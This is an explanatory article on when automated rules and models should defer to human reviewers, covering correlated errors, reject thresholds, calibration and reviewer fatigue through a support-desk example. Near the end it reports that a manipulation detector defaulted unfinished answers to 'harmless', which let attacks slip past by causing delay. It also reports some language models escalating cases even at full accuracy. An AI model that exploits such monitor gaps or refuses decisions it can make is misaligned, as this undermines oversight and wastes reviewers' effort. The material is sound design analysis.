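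In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

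Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared failures came from natural mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from one university also failed together with programs from the other, so having the same teachers doesn't fully explain the shared failures.

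The programs were short and students wrote them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. But a model and a rule could easily fail on the same input too. If the support desk trains its model on English messages and chooses an English keyword, both may miss an urgent message in Spanish.

### Agreement between language models

Language models also share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether the same claims were true. Suppose that the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

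p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, close to what the study found for the models' written answers, both accept 2.1%. In the study, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Checking each model's answers for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each has made an error. But this check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

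Choosing models from different families helped only a little. One comparison used readings of the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. In it, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they are more likely to agree with each other when both are wrong.

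Adding more models to a vote has mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, a vote among 21 combinations of models and prompts did better than any single combination. The errors there were correlated too, and the researchers estimate that the 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

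Shared errors also undermine attempts to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), this research began with Dawid and Skene, who graded doctors without knowing the right answers to their cases. In the simplest version, which uses yes/no questions, two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 82% of cases if their errors are independent. With three classifiers whose errors are independent and that are each right more than half the time, evaluators can calculate each one's error rate from how often each pair agrees. But if all three make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the calculation gives each an error rate of zero.

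### Checking cases where everyone agrees

The most direct way to estimate shared errors is to label some cases where the rule and the model agree and some where no rule fires. The Amazon team did something similar with 12,726 computer-generated labels for product information. The majority vote differed from 1,416 of them, and experts settled those cases. The team accepted the other 11,310 automatically but had an expert check a sample of 400.

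The expert overturned 12 of the 400, or 3%, which lowered the team's estimate of the original labels' accuracy from 92.6% to 90.5%. All 12 were cases where the 21 votes had been split. The expert found no errors among the 100 unanimous cases in the sample, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 2% or 3%.

At the support desk, the 9,200 unchanged messages contain 280 errors, so a random sample of 400 would also contain about 12, but most of those would be false alarms. To look for missed emergencies, staff should sample from the 8,500 messages that the system did not mark as urgent. Only 80 of these are urgent, so a sample of 400 would include about four.

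Staff could probably find more missed emergencies by sampling heavily from messages that the model scored just below its threshold. They would have to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total, and they should still check some messages with very low scores, in case some of those are emergencies too. They can sample this way only if the log contains the raw probabilities.

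## When a rule should pass the case to a person

Of the 800 support-desk messages on which the rule overrode the model, the rule was right on 420 and the model on 380. Neither is reliable on these messages, so the desk might do better to have a person read them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review costs, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

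### Chow's reject rule

In 1970 Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its probability of error is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes/no questions. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it answers "yes" above 80% and "no" below 20%. If the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error, the classifier should always answer, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

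In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents that can ask a person for help. They prove that an agent minimizes its expected cost by acting only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Neither version counts the cost of the reviewer's own errors. At the support desk, let p be the probability that a message is urgent, M the cost of missing an urgent message, F the cost of a false alarm, r the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. The expected costs of the three options are:

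- marking the message as urgent: (1 − p)F
- leaving it unmarked: pM
- sending it to the reviewer: r + e[pM + (1 − p)F]

The desk should escalate if the third cost is the lowest. Suppose a missed urgent message costs 20, a review costs 2 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. The table shows the total cost for the 800 messages.

| | False alarm costs 1 | False alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Override (mark all as urgent) | 380 | 3,800 |
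| Keep the model's answer | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Escalate | 2,039 | 2,210 |

Escalating costs 1,600 for the reviews and 420 for the 21 urgent messages that the reviewer misses. The reviewer also raises 19 false alarms, which add 19 if each costs 1 and 190 if each costs 10. The desk should therefore override in the first case and escalate in the second. The two options cost the same when a false alarm costs about 5.6.

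These totals combine all 800 messages, but in the earlier two-keyword example the rule worked much better for one keyword than the other. The next table shows the results for each keyword separately, counting each false alarm as 10.

| Word | Urgent messages | Override | Keep the model's answer | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outage" | 360 of 400 | 400 | 7,200 | 1,180 |
| "Refund" | 60 of 400 | 3,400 | 1,200 | 1,030 |

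The best policy is to override on "outage" and escalate on "refund". Its total cost is 1,430, about a third less than escalating everything, and it needs half as many reviews. Disagreement between the rule and the model is not enough to justify a review. They disagree 400 times on "outage", but the rule is right so often that reviewing those cases would cost more than it saves.

### Training the model around the reviewer

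The calculation so far takes the model as given, whereas learning to defer trains the model and the choice of who decides together. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) minimize the system's total loss, which is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on. If the decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every case, this reduces to the older approach of applying a fixed penalty whenever the model declines a case.

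In one example, a model is bad at detecting a form of melanoma that lacks pigment. A fixed penalty for passing on a case would lead the model to send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

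Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a system meant only to minimize errors should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Their method adds "defer" to the classifier's possible outputs and trains it on past cases that include the expert's decisions. They also explain that training the classifier first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterward can be a mistake, because a simple classifier may use its limited capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway.

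For example, suppose half of the desk's messages concern billing and half concern technical faults, and the reviewer is right on 98% of the billing messages but only 70% of the technical ones. A model trained alone is right on 80% of each kind. If the desk sends all billing messages to the reviewer and the rest to the model, the system is right 89% of the time. A model trained together with the deferral choice might be right on 90% of technical messages but only 60% of billing messages. Since the reviewer still handles billing, the system's accuracy would rise to 94%.

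But this model is worse on its own, at 75% instead of 80%. Like a robot trained behind a safety shield, it has a weakness that nobody notices while the other part of the system works. If the reviewers went on strike, the desk would do better with the model trained alone.

The experiments support deferring some cases to people, but they provide less evidence about real reviewers. Madras and colleagues found that models that can defer made the system more accurate and less biased, but they simulated the decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag also used synthetic experts in some tests, including the one on chest X-rays. A system trained on one team's decisions may defer the wrong cases after the staff changes.

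### When language models choose to escalate

An AI agent based on a language model often decides whether to escalate a case to a person without an explicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model received a case and a note saying how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases. It predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

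| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means that, by this estimate, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing any rule, so it should measure this behavior again for every new model.

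Some models did better when told the costs. When an error cost four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice 62% of the time without cost information and 64% with it. This rose to 79% when it also reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both changes.

Further training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score then fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. The training had taught it to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own accuracy.

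*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a threshold for an agent that can hand a task to a fallible "senior". If the senior is right 95% of the time, the penalty for asking is 2 and the penalty for an error is 20, then the agent should escalate when its own chance of success is below 95% − 2/20 = 85%. If the agent would also incur a penalty of 1 for finishing the task itself, the threshold rises to 90%, because escalating avoids that penalty.

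### Two stages and their shared errors

Many designs from 2026 escalate cases to a stronger model before a person, or instead of one. The first stage is often a "typed decision model", which takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer. TypeSafe sells one called Jev. According to *ThinkJev* (2026), Jev's documentation recommends sending low-confidence decisions to a person.

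*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev with GPT-6 as the second stage and a confidence threshold of 0.8. In one test, Jev alone was right 92.9% of the time and GPT-6 alone 92.5%. Together they reached 94.2%, with GPT-6 handling only 15.1% of the cases. In another test, Jev alone was right 81.0% of the time and GPT-6 alone 93.1%. Together they reached 88.9%, less than GPT-6 alone, even though GPT-6 handled 45.1% of the cases.

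*Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research, concludes that the benefit of escalation depends on how much the two stages' errors differ.

Errors that the first stage passes with confidence also never reach the second stage. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives their share of all items as π(1 − r), where π is the share of items that need correction and r is the share of those that the first stage escalates. If 10% of items need correction and the first stage escalates 80% of them, 2% of all items are errors that no reviewer will see. To find them, a team has to sample the items that the first stage passed, just as it samples cases where the rule and the model agree.

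### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are right, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when they are wrong. For example, if one error is as bad as four reviews, the model should act when its confidence is at least 75%. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will therefore act, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews per decision, compared with 1 if every such case went to a faultless reviewer.

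In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) measured this loss for Laya, an openly available decision model, on short messages in Portuguese. When an error counted as much as 10 reviews, the correct threshold was 90%. With Laya's original probabilities, errors and reviews together were equivalent to 0.99 reviews per message, so the system saved almost nothing compared with having a person review everything. Recalibrating the probabilities reduced the total to 0.79. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, the total was 3.04 before recalibration and 1.28 after it, so even the recalibrated system was worse than reviewing every message.

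Underconfidence causes problems too. Suppose a missed urgent ticket costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the system should mark a ticket as urgent if the probability is above about 5%. If the true probability is 2% but the model reports 10%, the system will raise a needless alarm. *TypedBench* (2026) found this problem in a test of ticket priorities. When giving a ticket too low a priority was the costlier error, acting on the probabilities of the two most accurate models cost more than following their top answers. For the weaker models, using the probabilities saved money.

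The meaning of a "confidence" score can change with a software update. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined Ollama, a program for running such models, which calculates confidence from the probabilities alone. Its formula changed between two versions. For probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, the old version reports a confidence of 0.632 and the new one 0.844. If cases below 0.8 go to a person, this case would be escalated before the update and decided automatically afterward, even though the model and the probabilities are the same.

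The wording of the question also matters. Delaunay asked several models whether patients needed "immediate care", intending the term to cover only those who needed resuscitation. Most models also answered yes for many urgent but less critical patients. With that limit written into the question, one model's accuracy rose from 71% to 97%.

Despite these failures, confidence can help to decide which cases to review first, even where its exact value is unreliable. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's probabilities well calibrated when it chose among several options. In Brom and Weigang's tests, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 80% to 96% of the time.

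### Choosing a threshold from data

A team can choose its threshold from labeled cases instead of relying on the stated probabilities, for example by taking the lowest threshold at which the automatic decisions were 95% accurate. The measured accuracy at that threshold only just reaches the target, so the true accuracy can easily be lower. Brom and Weigang found that this method missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a threshold chosen for a target error rate of 10% had an error rate of 9.2% on the data used to choose it and 14.0% on new data.

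A stricter method, Learn then Test, accepts a threshold only with strong statistical evidence that it meets the target. The method kept the promised accuracy in all 190 evaluations. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports a similar difference. Thresholds that simply met the risk limit on test data exceeded it in 51.7% of settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn then Test.

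Learn then Test, the stricter method, sends more messages to reviewers. With a promised accuracy of 99% on the Portuguese messages, the simple method let Jev decide 848 of every 1,000 on average, while Learn then Test let it decide 338. Whether the extra safety is worth 510 more reviews per 1,000 messages depends on how serious an error would be.

The guarantee also covers only cases like those in the labeled sample. When Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev in English and applied it to 51 other locales (combinations of language and region), a guarantee of 95% accuracy held in only 8. Ordinary typing errors could also make a guarantee fail. A support desk that starts serving customers in a new language should therefore choose its threshold again.

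### Limited reviewers and delay

Reviewing one case delays any others that are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes this delay into account and shows that the best threshold for escalation depends on the length of the queue. As the queue grows, the system should accept answers it would otherwise have escalated. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers could keep up but became essential when they couldn't. The analysis assumes that reviewers are always right, which favors escalation.

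If a false alarm at the support desk costs 10, escalating a changed message costs about 2.76 on average and overriding costs 4.75, a difference of about 2. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes per message and each minute of waiting costs 0.05. A message that joins 19 others will take 40 minutes, at a cost of 2, which cancels the advantage of escalation. Escalating it also delays any messages that arrive behind it, so the desk should switch to overriding before the queue gets that long.

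Reviews also provide the labels a system learns from. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns nothing about the accuracy of answers it accepts. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops escalating that type and gets no labels that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes low accuracy until it has enough reviews to justify a higher estimate. This is a good reason to keep reviewing a small random sample even when overriding is cheaper.

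A slower process can also fail to finish. In one of Delaunay's tests, a model that reasoned before answering had to detect attempts to manipulate an AI system. It reached its output limit before answering on 39% of the attacks but only 3% of the harmless messages. The system treated an unfinished answer as "harmless", so it caught only 55% of the attacks. Designers of an escalation rule need to decide what happens if no answer comes back in time, and the default should not favor whoever can cause the delay.

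### Tired and trusting reviewers

The reviewer's 5% error rate in the example may rise, because people tend to pay less attention to warnings after many needless ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The inattention of Uber's operator suggests that it is hard to stay alert when a system rarely needs help. If a false alarm costs 10, overriding costs less than escalating only when the desk's reviewer errs more than 18% of the time. If the desk also sends the reviewer hundreds of easy messages and the error rate doubles to 10%, the cost of escalating the original 800 rises from 2,210 to 2,820, not counting the extra reviews. The desk can measure the reviewer's error rate by mixing in messages whose correct answers it already knows.

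Reviewers may also defer to the answer on the screen, as some staff in Allegheny County probably did when the "mandatory" label was wrong. A reviewer who always accepts the displayed answer adds cost and delay without correcting anything.

Display order then matters because the rule and the model make different mistakes. The table gives the total cost for the 800 messages if the reviewer accepts the first answer shown without checking in some share of cases and errs 5% of the time in the rest. A false alarm costs 10.

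| Share accepted without checking | Rule's answer shown first | Model's answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,210 | 2,210 |
| 30% | 3,167 | 4,547 |
| 100% | 5,400 | 10,000 |

Overriding costs 3,800, so at 30%, escalation is still worthwhile if the reviewer sees the rule's answer first, but not if the reviewer sees the model's first. For "refund" messages alone, showing the model's answer first would be better because the rule is usually wrong about them.

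The desk could instead ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them either answer. This takes more time when seeing an answer would have helped, but it gives the desk a label that neither the rule nor the model has influenced. The desk could vary the order at random and compare reviewers' errors to find out which order works best.

### When a fixed override is better

A fixed override is better than escalation when the law leaves no choice. If a bank may not lend to anyone under 18, a reviewer can only confirm the refusal or break the law. A reviewer is still useful when the facts are in doubt, such as when an applicant's date of birth looks like a typing error. The reviewer would then correct the input and leave the rule in place.

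A rule also has to act alone when there is no time for review. A safety shield must replace a robot's dangerous action before the robot moves, and Uber's late warning shows that a person can be alerted without having time to respond. The rule's action needs to be safe in such cases, and people can examine the recorded decisions afterward.

The remaining case is an error that does little harm and is easy to reverse. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 2, a review to prevent the false alarm isn't worthwhile, however often the rule is wrong. A support agent who opens a message that isn't urgent can move it back. But if false alarms become so common that real emergencies wait behind them, each one causes a greater loss than the few seconds it takes to move. Once that loss exceeds about 5.6, the desk should start sending the changed messages to a reviewer.
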